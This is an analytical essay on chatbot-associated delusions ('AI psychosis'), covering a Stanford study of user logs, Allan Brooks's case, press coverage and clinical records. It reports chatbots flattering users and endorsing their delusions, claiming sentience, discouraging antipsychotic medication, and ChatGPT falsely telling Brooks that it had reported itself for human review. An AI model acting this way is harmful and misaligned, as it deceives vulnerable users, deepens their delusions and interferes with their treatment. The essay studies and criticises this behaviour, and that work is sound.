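Jared Moore and colleagues included those logs in their study of 391,562 messages. Moore told Futurism that his team had previously used simulations and that real users' data seemed the natural next step. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt harmed by a chatbot to upload their conversations. Some participants came through the Human Line Project and others through journalists, who had already checked the events described in the logs. The final sample was 4,761 conversations from 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

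Nine logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved an AI the user believed was sentient. Six contained rituals. One user had the chatbot write an incantation to preserve its personality, then pasted the incantation into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the user that this had built a kind of consciousness. This private log shows much the same practice that Lopez saw spreading between strangers.

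The team wrote 28 codes describing things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message against the codes that applied to it. They then checked 560 of the model's judgements, comparing each with the judgements of three human raters.

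The model agreed with the human majority in 77.9 per cent of these checks. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Given how often the model and the humans each answered yes, chance alone would produce agreement of about 48.9 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.566

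A score of zero would mean agreement no better than chance, and one would mean perfect agreement. The human raters reached only 0.613 among themselves on a related measure, so unclear categories account for a good part of the disagreement.

The model flagged 116 cases that the humans rejected and missed only 8 of the 191 that they identified. In the half of the test that used randomly chosen messages, it gave 49 positive labels, while the human majority gave 25. The published percentages are therefore probably too high on average, although the model agreed with the humans much more on some codes than on others.

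| What the model looked for | Share of messages, averaged over users | Flags the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or praises the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
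| Chatbot claims or implies it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

Although the samples are tiny, the figures for claimed sentience and romance seem fairly reliable, unlike those for grand significance and summaries.

The paper's introduction reports sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages, but a chart in the same paper and Moore and colleagues' later summary both give more than 70 per cent, which is the safer figure. The paper also gives both 15 and 19 as the number of users who showed romantic interest. According to its appendix, all 19 sent at least one message that counted as romantic, and 15 sent five or more.

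The third discrepancy is more serious. In one passage, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 per cent of cases after a user expressed violent thoughts, but the figure is 33.3 per cent in the chart and the later summary. The chart also shows the chatbot discouraging violence in 16.7 per cent of cases, so the passage seems to have used that figure by mistake. Even the 33.3 per cent figure is unreliable, because it rests on 82 messages from users, only two of whom sent five or more. When human raters checked 10 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, they confirmed only 3.

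After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4 per cent of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9 per cent of the time, and the raters again confirmed 3 in 10 of the flags in that category.

To study conversation length, the team asked how many messages were still to come after a message of a given kind, compared with other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. For each code they fitted

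log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

and the exponential of β₁ gives the ratio between the two. For messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience, more than 50 per cent more conversation followed, against more than double for romance. If people declare love mainly in conversations that were going to be long anyway, the equation gives the same result, and the authors accept that these topics could be a consequence of overuse as well as a cause.

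The logs also vary widely in size. The two largest hold 48 per cent of all the messages, while five contain only one conversation each. Of the messages whose model could be identified, 81 per cent involved GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent involved its successor, GPT-5, which still produced sycophantic and delusional replies. The paper acknowledges that, without a comparison group, researchers can use its codes to describe a spiral but not to identify one.

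Eleven of the logs have timestamps, and each covers between 346 and 1,006 days. Much of that time was probably ordinary use. Still, these logs recorded each decline as it happened, and these researchers began collecting them only in September 2025.

### Allan Brooks tries to report the problem

Brooks's case shows what could happen when a user noticed the harm and tried to tell the company. He is a Canadian small-business owner and father who was then 47 and had no psychiatric history. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He kept raising doubts, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty occasions on which ChatGPT reassured him that the discovery was real. A second opinion from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini,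 helped him break free of the delusion.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. It runs to more than a million words. Near the end, Brooks realised the mathematics was worthless and told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. According to Futurism, he demanded, "Prove to me you're self reporting." ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. According to Nolan, it then claimed that the session had produced several critical flags and that a human would review it as a high-severity incident.

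ChatGPT had no such ability, but its claims were so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. Ordinary users had no one to ask, and those who believed they had already filed a report had less reason to file a real one.

Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, sending excerpts and describing the psychological harm. Adler found the replies largely generic. They included advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the trust and safety team. Eugene Torres's message to the same support desk had gone unanswered for some time. Some users complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, and others complained on Reddit.

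Adler's most important claim is that OpenAI already had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks. He says the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If he is right, this part of the delay had little to do with the difficulty of spotting the pattern, since a program could detect it message by message. But he was working from outside the company by then, and the transcript can't show what OpenAI's monitoring systems recorded at the time. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to people in distress.

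### How far to trust a forum

Forum users spotted both harms before any institution did, and no one had to make a diagnosis first. A psychiatrist has to decide whether a patient is ill, and a lawyer has to find an injury worth suing over. But a woman whose partner has started calling himself a superior being can describe his behavior on a forum, and others with similar partners can reply the same evening.

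Forum posts don't show how many users the cases came from. The Times put ChatGPT's users at 500 million in June 2025, and Tan's essay a few months later put the weekly figure above 700 million. Growth on that scale would produce 40 per cent more bad experiences, and presumably more posts about them, even if the risk to each user had not changed. A famous thread prompts still more posts, because people who had kept quiet about an odd experience now have a name for it. So a wave of posts in 2025 can't by itself show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous that year.

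Imitation makes the later posts weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Once the term "ChatGPT psychosis" was circulating, some people would fit an ordinary quarrel or an existing illness to it, and others would copy the personas they had read about. The Replika posts from before 2021 don't have this problem, and neither does Tan's stay in hospital, which came months before the thread. Accounts from before spring 2025 with dates that other people can verify are therefore better evidence of when the harm began.

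Forums also miss people who do not think they are ill, which may be most people with delusions. These users post theories and revelations, which moderators reasonably remove as spam. A moderator who deletes thirty such posts in a month has noticed something a researcher would want to know, but the deletions also destroy the evidence. Dependence is easier to detect on a forum because people can feel the distress and describe it. This may be part of why researchers described dependence on Replika in 2022, but described delusions only after enough relatives had compared notes.

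Adding the forum cases to those from other sources would count some people more than once. Brooks, for example, is a plaintiff and the subject of both press coverage and Adler's analysis. He also helps at the Human Line Project, and Moore's team thank him for putting them in touch with participants. Some of the 19 had already told their stories to the press, and many also gave interviews to Yang's team.

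Morrin (2026) proposes a system in which patients could consent to donate their transcripts and researchers could link them to health outcomes. That would supply the diagnoses the Stanford logs lack. The system would also need transcripts from people who came to no harm, who have less reason to hand over a year of private conversation. Donors would also be risking their privacy. Stanford's licence for DelusionEval, a test dataset built on similar transcripts, requires anyone who finds a way to re-identify the people in it to report it promptly.

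## Investigative journalism and the coverage of 2025

While forum moderators were deleting users' theories and revelations, reporters were receiving similar ones by email. Kashmir Hill, who writes about technology and privacy for the New York Times, began receiving them in March 2025. The senders claimed to have made great discoveries and said ChatGPT had advised them to write to her. In an interview for The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), she said she had received odd emails for decades but none like these. She gave the example of someone who believed that billionaires were building bunkers because AI would end the world, and who had a plan to save it.

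Hill wrote back and interviewed the senders. Each delusion was different, but the conversations followed the same pattern. ChatGPT told users they had found something amazing, they asked what to do next, and it recommended telling the world and supplied a list of reporters. Many of the senders seemed stable, although Hill had assumed they were mentally unwell. Some had talked to ChatGPT for four hours on a sleepless night, believed it enough to email Hill, and were later unsure whether any of it was true.

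That January she had published an article about a woman in a six-month relationship with a ChatGPT persona called Leo. The woman loved Leo although she knew he was not real. The Times covered attachment to ChatGPT five months before it covered delusions, but as one woman's love story. Most of the coverage that followed was about delusions.

### How each newsroom found its cases

Rolling Stone published first, in May 2025. Its reporter Miles Klee worked from the r/ChatGPT thread and talked to partners and relatives. He later described one of them, whom he calls Kat, in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. Her husband started using a chatbot around 2023 to compose messages to her, then began asking it philosophical questions. Within a few weeks she hardly recognised him. At their last meeting he made her turn off her phone before telling her that he had access to mind-blowing secrets.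 This account depends on one spouse's memory of a marriage that broke down.

Futurism published *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) in June. The article draws on accounts from users' relatives and friends, all anonymous, but does not say how many there were. More of them got in touch during the reporting, and some sent screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read secret CIA files with his mind. Futurism showed the exchanges to two psychiatrists, Nina Vasan of Stanford and Ragy Girgis of Columbia, who both thought ChatGPT's replies were harmful. Because they reviewed conversations and did not examine the users, their opinions are better evidence about the chatbot than about the users' illnesses. When Futurism asked OpenAI whether it knew that people were having breakdowns while using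 ChatGPT, the company replied with a short statement about its safeguards.

The Times article of 13 June drew on named people and a complete transcript, which Futurism's reporting mostly lacked. Hill had Eugene Torres's 2,000-page transcript, his mother's account of his health, and an interview with Alexander Taylor's father. The article appeared three months after her first emails.

The Wall Street Journal's coverage began in July with Julie Jargon's profile of Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who went to hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a scientific breakthrough. According to the newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, her colleagues Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler then collected ChatGPT conversations that search engines had indexed and looked for delusional exchanges. In early August, they reported finding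 exchanges about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries.

This was the best sampling method of the summer, because the people in those logs had not complained to anyone or answered a reporter's appeal. But users who make a conversation public may be especially likely to think it contains a revelation, and the logs don't show what happened to them afterwards. The entry also claims that the similarities between cases demonstrate a potential risk in the bot's basic programming. The similarities do suggest a common mechanism, but finding out how often it operates would require counting the harmless conversations too.

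Later that August, a tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, led Jargon to Stein-Erik Soelberg. She and Kessler went through dozens of hours of material he had posted about his conversations with ChatGPT. Her coverage of Soelberg brought another tip, which led to the case of Jonathan Gavalas, which involved Gemini. Futurism printed an address for tips in the middle of its article. Reporters can find rare events efficiently by following one case to the next, but they can't use this method to estimate how rare those events are.

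### What set off the wave

A more flattering model, expanded memory and a growing number of users could each have caused more delusions in spring 2025, while emails to reporters could only have made existing cases easier to see. The table lists changes to ChatGPT alongside the cases and messages with known dates.

| Date | Changes to ChatGPT | Cases and messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Kat's husband starts using a chatbot and changes within weeks |
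| 2024 | GPT-4o (May); first memory feature | John Jacquez goes to hospital and Anthony Tan begins his philosophical project (both September) |
| March 2025 | | Emails reach Hill and OpenAI's executives |
| April 2025 | Memory extends to all past conversations; OpenAI releases and withdraws a flattering update | Micky Small spends up to 10 hours a day or more with ChatGPT |
| May 2025 | | Torres's spiral; Brooks's begins; Rolling Stone publishes |

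Neither of the April changes can have started the wave, because Hill was already receiving emails in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also got an influx of messages that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Also in March, a woman complained to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Either change may still have made the wave larger.

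Cases from April itself are little help. Small, a Los Angeles writer, was already relying on ChatGPT for her work at the start of the month, according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). The hours she spent on it rose just as OpenAI was changing both ChatGPT's memory and its underlying model.

GPT-4o fits the dates of the cases better than the April update does. Hill considers the model sycophantic even without that update, and she told The Verge that it linked all the stories she had worked on. But most ChatGPT users got GPT-4o, so almost any set of cases from that spring would have involved it, whether or not it caused them. If Kat's dates are right, her husband changed before GPT-4o existed. The effect of ChatGPT's memory is also hard to isolate. Futurism saw exchanges in which ChatGPT used the names of friends and family from earlier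 sessions in conspiracies, but nobody had a comparable group of users with memory switched off.

Growth in users doesn't easily explain why the emails began so suddenly. Hill mentioned only "dozens" of emails, but suppose she received 30 in half a year, when ChatGPT had about 500 million users. In 2024 it already had well over 100 million, who at the same rate would have sent her at least six in half a year. She remembered none, and if the average were six, the chance of getting none would be about one in 400. The calculation fails if ChatGPT had only recently begun to recommend reporters, which is quite possible.

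The emails can't account for the whole wave either, because Klee and Futurism heard mainly from relatives, whom no chatbot had told to write. The evidence rules out the April changes as the start of the wave, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, the older memory feature and people spending more hours with ChatGPT each contributed. Finding out would have required comparing rates of harm by model version, memory setting and hours of use, and only OpenAI had the data.

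### Nearly 50 crises

In November 2025 the Times reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* notes that one of the three was Adam Raine, so the count covers suicidal crises as well as delusions.

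Almost one in five of these people went to hospital, but that share reflects which crises reach a newspaper. OpenAI's estimate from the previous month implied that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, more than 11,000 times the number of people reporters had counted. The two figures are hardly comparable, because reporters counted people whose crises they knew about, while OpenAI estimated how many users showed possible signs in their messages, without knowing what happened to them.

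Other lists of cases appeared around the same time, but adding their counts together would be a mistake. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) refers to an analysis of 43 cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), an MIT study, built its simulated users partly from news stories and lawsuits, including those about Jaswant Singh Chail, the Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Taylor.

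Later accounts of a case can also report a feared outcome as one that happened. Futurism interviewed the sister of a woman with schizophrenia who stopped her medication after ChatGPT told her she did not have the illness. The sister described strange behaviour and thought a psychotic episode was inevitable. The MIT study has an entry for what appears to be the same woman, but it lists the outcome as a relapse or worsening delusions.

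### Did the coverage create cases?

Some people come to fit a category once they know it exists. Philosophers call this a looping effect, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) raises it as a reason for care in making "AI psychosis" a diagnosis. Social media can strengthen this effect. Klee discussed a woman whose 25-part TikTok series about her psychiatrist drew hundreds of thousands of viewers a day. During one livestream, Anthropic's chatbot Claude told her that the world was watching and healing because of her courage. She denies having had delusions, but the exchange shows how having an audience can lead a chatbot to flatter a user more.

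ChatGPT recommended Hill to users as "empathetic" and "grounded", and as someone who had researched AI herself, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. Her June article probably made ChatGPT even more likely to recommend her. The number of emails she received after it was published is therefore a poor guide to whether delusions were becoming more common.

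The May article cannot have caused the first cases, because the March emails, the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and Tan's time in hospital all came before it. Coverage also ended at least one delusional spiral. James, a man from upstate New York who asked to go by his middle name, said in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still committed to freeing it when he read the Times article about Allan Brooks and, a few paragraphs in, recognised himself. He now moderates the support group that Brooks helped to found.

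Reporters over-sampled dramatic cases. When Etienne Brisson began looking for people like his relative, he messaged about 25 Reddit users in a week and got around 10 replies, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. His group later put members in touch with reporters. All five people CBS News interviewed for one story belonged to a support group, so later outlets partly drew on the same pool of people.

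*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that, because so many people use chatbots, it may be misleading to call AI the main cause of psychotic symptoms, and that chatbots may instead aggravate problems users already have. That caution about cause is fair, but it doesn't contradict the pattern the reporters found, since a product can badly harm a small, vulnerable minority while most people use it safely. Altman conceded roughly this when he wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. Clinicians told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk.

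Hill does not claim to know how common these cases are. She told The Verge that the companies' data probably holds part of the answer, and suggested looking for people who used ChatGPT eight hours a day for three weeks and then disappeared. She was almost more worried by milder cases, which rarely become news stories. In some of these, ChatGPT had apparently convinced people with an ordinary consumer complaint that they had uncovered a scandal.

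The name "AI psychosis" was the weakest part of the coverage. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Hart (2025) in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* that "psychosis" may be a misnomer. Klee came to prefer "AI delusion", and Hill uses "delusional spirals". *An Echo Chamber of One* argues that "AI psychosis" implies a cause nobody has established, may stigmatise people, and could draw attention away from other kinds of harm. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) object in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that the name makes a familiar kind of delusion sound new.

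Still, the name "AI psychosis", though inaccurate, gave people something to search for and helped them find one another. 404 Media reported that David, who had felt he was talking to a cult member, had no way to describe what was happening to his friend until he heard the phrase. A more careful term might have taken longer to reach him.

### What clinicians had by then

When Hart's article appeared in August 2025, much of what psychiatrists knew about the problem came from anecdotes and the press. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Hart that clinicians still rarely asked at-risk patients about AI use and that some in the field dismissed the idea as scaremongering. The clinical warning Futurism cited in its June article was a 2023 hypothesis by Søren Dinesen Østergaard that described no patients.

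The Danish review of psychiatric notes seems to have circulated late in 2025, about half a year after the Rolling Stone story, and was formally published in 2026. An American review, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), came out on 7 October 2026, 17 months after that story. In between, the Times published its own survey of clinicians. As late as June 2026, the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* noted that reports of the phenomenon had come mainly from the news media.

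These studies of patient records are not fully independent of the coverage. A chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if the patient or a relative mentions it, or a clinician asks about it, and someone records it. After the summer of 2025, patients and relatives had more reason to mention chatbots, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them and record the answers.

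## Clinical case reports and hospital records

Clinicians had a published reason to ask about chatbots two years before that summer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, presented the 2023 hypothesis in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The editorial appeared online in August and in print in November, so a lag counted from online publication is three months longer than one counted from print.

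Østergaard had tried ChatGPT himself and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* (2025). As Dolan summarises in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), Østergaard thought the conflict between a chatbot seeming alive and the user knowing it is a machine could set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that he also argued that few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

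He made up examples of the delusions he expected. One imagined patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Another had stayed up all night using the chatbot, devised a way to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emailed the plan to Al Gore. Nineteen months later, Kashmir Hill was receiving emails from real users about their plans to save the world.

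He was less accurate about the mechanism. By 2025 he mainly blamed sycophancy, which can affect users who know what a chatbot is.

He returned to the question in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), which he submitted on 24 July 2025 and the journal accepted two days later. Since the first editorial he had heard from users, journalists and especially relatives, who described long sessions in which odd ideas became convictions. Neither Dolan nor the university says when these messages arrived or how many there were. If some came in 2023 or 2024, he had an early sign of the pattern that was not public. Monthly views of the old editorial rose from about 100 in May 2025 to more than 1,300 in June, the month the Times article appeared.

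Few clinicians had taken up the warning in the meantime. Patel and Hussain (2024), in *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?*, cautioned that popular chatbots might reinforce vulnerable users' thoughts, but their main concern was crime. Østergaard told his university that he was "quite certain" chatbots could cause delusions, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" without evidence. He asked for interviews with patients, experiments, and case reports by professionals who had examined the patient.

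### The first patients in the journals

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such reports, came from San Francisco and describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they functioned. After 36 hours without sleep on call, she began using GPT-4o and soon asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT told her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. After she spent another night without sleep, it told her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother.

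She had slept very little, was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a history of depression, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her delusions cleared up in hospital on an antipsychotic. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and these delusions arose largely without reinforcement from it.

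Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse makes the chatbot's role look more coincidental, but they had read the logs from before the first episode and concluded that ChatGPT clearly helped the original delusions to form. Lost sleep and the stimulant were present both times, while ChatGPT's encouragement was present mainly the first time. Comparing the episodes can't establish whether the chatbot's role was coincidental, because one psychotic episode makes another more likely and the second delusion reused the content of the first.

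In an interview with López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report, describes three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. Heavy use may be a symptom, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may make an illness that would have developed anyway start sooner or become more severe.

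*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, describes a man in his thirties whose case seems to fit the third possibility best. He had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause.

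His transcript shows that once he was ill, GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. It also told him he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his asking as a sign of strength. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it started his illness.

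*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and when she asked about past lives, it had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

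She had probably caught a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Mood disorders ran in her family, and doctors diagnosed her with bipolar disorder after a depressive episode two months later. That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become ill at some point anyway. But she recalled staying up for five hours a night talking to the chatbot, so it may have contributed by keeping her awake, regardless of what it said.

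*Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) suggests that a chatbot might worsen mania by reducing sleep, boosting an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts and encouraging hypersexuality. To test this, Østergaard pretended to be at least mildly manic in a conversation with ChatGPT. It praised his energy, drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency that responded to the planets. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could see the problem, it listed the risks accurately. He admits that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot's replies.

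### How the treating teams found out

In the girl's case, the clinicians learned of the chatbot from her parents. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust confirmed that he was spending hours each day with a chatbot he called Noah. It had agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. If his doctors had not learned this, they might have concluded that the drug did not work on him. They switched him to monthly injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because they made both changes together, it is not known how much each one helped.

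A Danish man in his twenties told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not pursue it. He had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market, an ability that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article by a journalist who had looked for Danish cases of chatbot-related delusions and found none. He contacted the journalist, who interviewed his psychiatrist. By then the psychiatrist had read the full chat log, which showed that the delusions were grandiose and led to a final diagnosis of a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

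His case is the hardest of these to explain without the chatbot. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, he used no drugs, and his smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep on most nights. He did have a thesis to finish, a dying relative and two newly ill parents. His symptoms eased in hospital while he kept talking to ChatGPT, and he never took the prescribed antipsychotic, so his recovery doesn't show what had made him ill. The psychiatrist wrote up the case with Østergaard in August 2026, and both believe ChatGPT played a causal role.

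These five patients can't show how often such cases occur, because doctors write up what strikes them as new. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote on social media in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. This was his own tally, not a published series. Joseph Pierre, who works at the same university, told López González that he had seen a handful of cases, so the two may have counted some of the same people. In January 2026 the Times surveyed a wider group of clinicians for *How Bad Are A.I. Delusions? We Asked People Treating Them*. Such a survey can include cases that nobody wrote down, but it can't supply a rate either, because clinicians who have seen a case are more likely to answer.

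### Two searches of hospital records

Two research teams have searched the notes that psychiatric services hold on thousands of patients, which they could do without waiting for doctors to write case reports.

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to 12 June 2025 | December 2022 to 15 April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 with any psychiatric contact | 215,712 receiving mental-health care |
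| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings | AI-related keywords, in patients with a psychotic diagnosis |
| Patients with relevant notes | 126 with a search term in their notes | 73 after raters removed incidental matches |
| Possible or judged harm | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28, all with psychosis |
| Other groups | 32 constructive use, 20 practical tasks | 17 neutral use, 28 with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use |

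The Danish researchers searched 10.7 million notes for two words and for likely misspellings of them suggested by ChatGPT. Two assessors read the 181 notes that matched and marked those in which chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms. This broad definition covered 38 patients, including six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Mania, compulsions and several other categories had fewer than five patients each. The researchers claim only that the notes are compatible with harm, although the study is usually reported as finding 38 patients harmed. That figure is also more than three times the number of patients with delusions.

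The search period ended the day before the Times published Eugene Torres's story. Rolling Stone's article had appeared in May, but clinicians wrote nearly all of these notes before chatbot-associated delusions became news. The Danish records are therefore good evidence that the pattern existed before the press reported it, although the assessors who later read the notes knew what they were looking for.

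At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and asked whether chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Two raters agreed on 86 per cent of patients, and a third settled the rest. The team sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's apparent role. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18, was the object of the delusion in 6, and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. One case fitted no category, and none fitted "coauthor", in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together. The lack of coauthor cases is weak evidence, because raters generally need to see the conversation to recognize joint authorship, and these raters had only the notes.

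Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. The team infers that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that clinicians usually take a longer history from a new patient and question the family too, so they have more chances to hear about a chatbot.

Patients in a first episode could still have a psychiatric history. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have already taken such medication. This is consistent with the low count of new-onset cases and with the case reports, in which most patients had an earlier condition or an obvious trigger.

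Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The rate rose from about one case every four months to about one a month, but the number of ChatGPT users also multiplied over the same years, and only 15 of the records name ChatGPT. The four earlier cases arguably matter more for the question of delay, because one hospital system had several relevant notes on file about a year before the public recognized the pattern.

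The study's prevalence figure of 0.013 per cent is 28 divided by 215,712, the number of people who received mental-health care, most of whom would never have had psychosis. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, which would need a much smaller denominator. If 5 per cent of the patients had such a diagnosis (an invented share, for illustration), the rate among them would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26 per cent, 20 times higher. The discussion also says that the 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania among its users, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted users with possible signs in a single week, whatever the cause, while Vanderbilt counted patients whose notes over 40 months linked a chatbot to their worsening.

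### What the notes leave out

A search of hospital records finds a clinician's note about a patient's chatbot use only if the note contains one of the search terms. ChatGPT was the only product name the Danish team searched for, so they would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI girlfriend". They would also have missed a note that a young man spends his evenings talking to Noah, if it didn't say that Noah was a chatbot.

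Surveys give some idea of how much chatbot use clinicians leave out of their notes. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that 25 to 50 per cent of the people surveyed use chatbots for their mental health. A quarter of the Danish patients would be about 13,500 people, but only 126 had notes containing any of the search terms. The Danish share may have been lower, because the surveys covered other countries and much of the Danish period came before chatbots were so popular. Even if only one patient in 20 had used a chatbot, clinicians mentioned it for fewer than 5 per cent of those users.

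*The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients tell their clinicians they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. A note such as "uses ChatGPT" would then look neutral. A clinician who has read about "AI psychosis" may also make the opposite error and blame a chatbot that the patient merely happened to be using.

The same problem affects the trend. Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the Danish study period, but Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks there are many more cases than the 38 patients identified. Researchers could track the share of chatbot mentions that describe harm to distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in asking, since asking more often should also turn up harmless use. A better solution is to ask every patient the same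 question at admission, as Bergson and colleagues recommend.

### Why the records came so late

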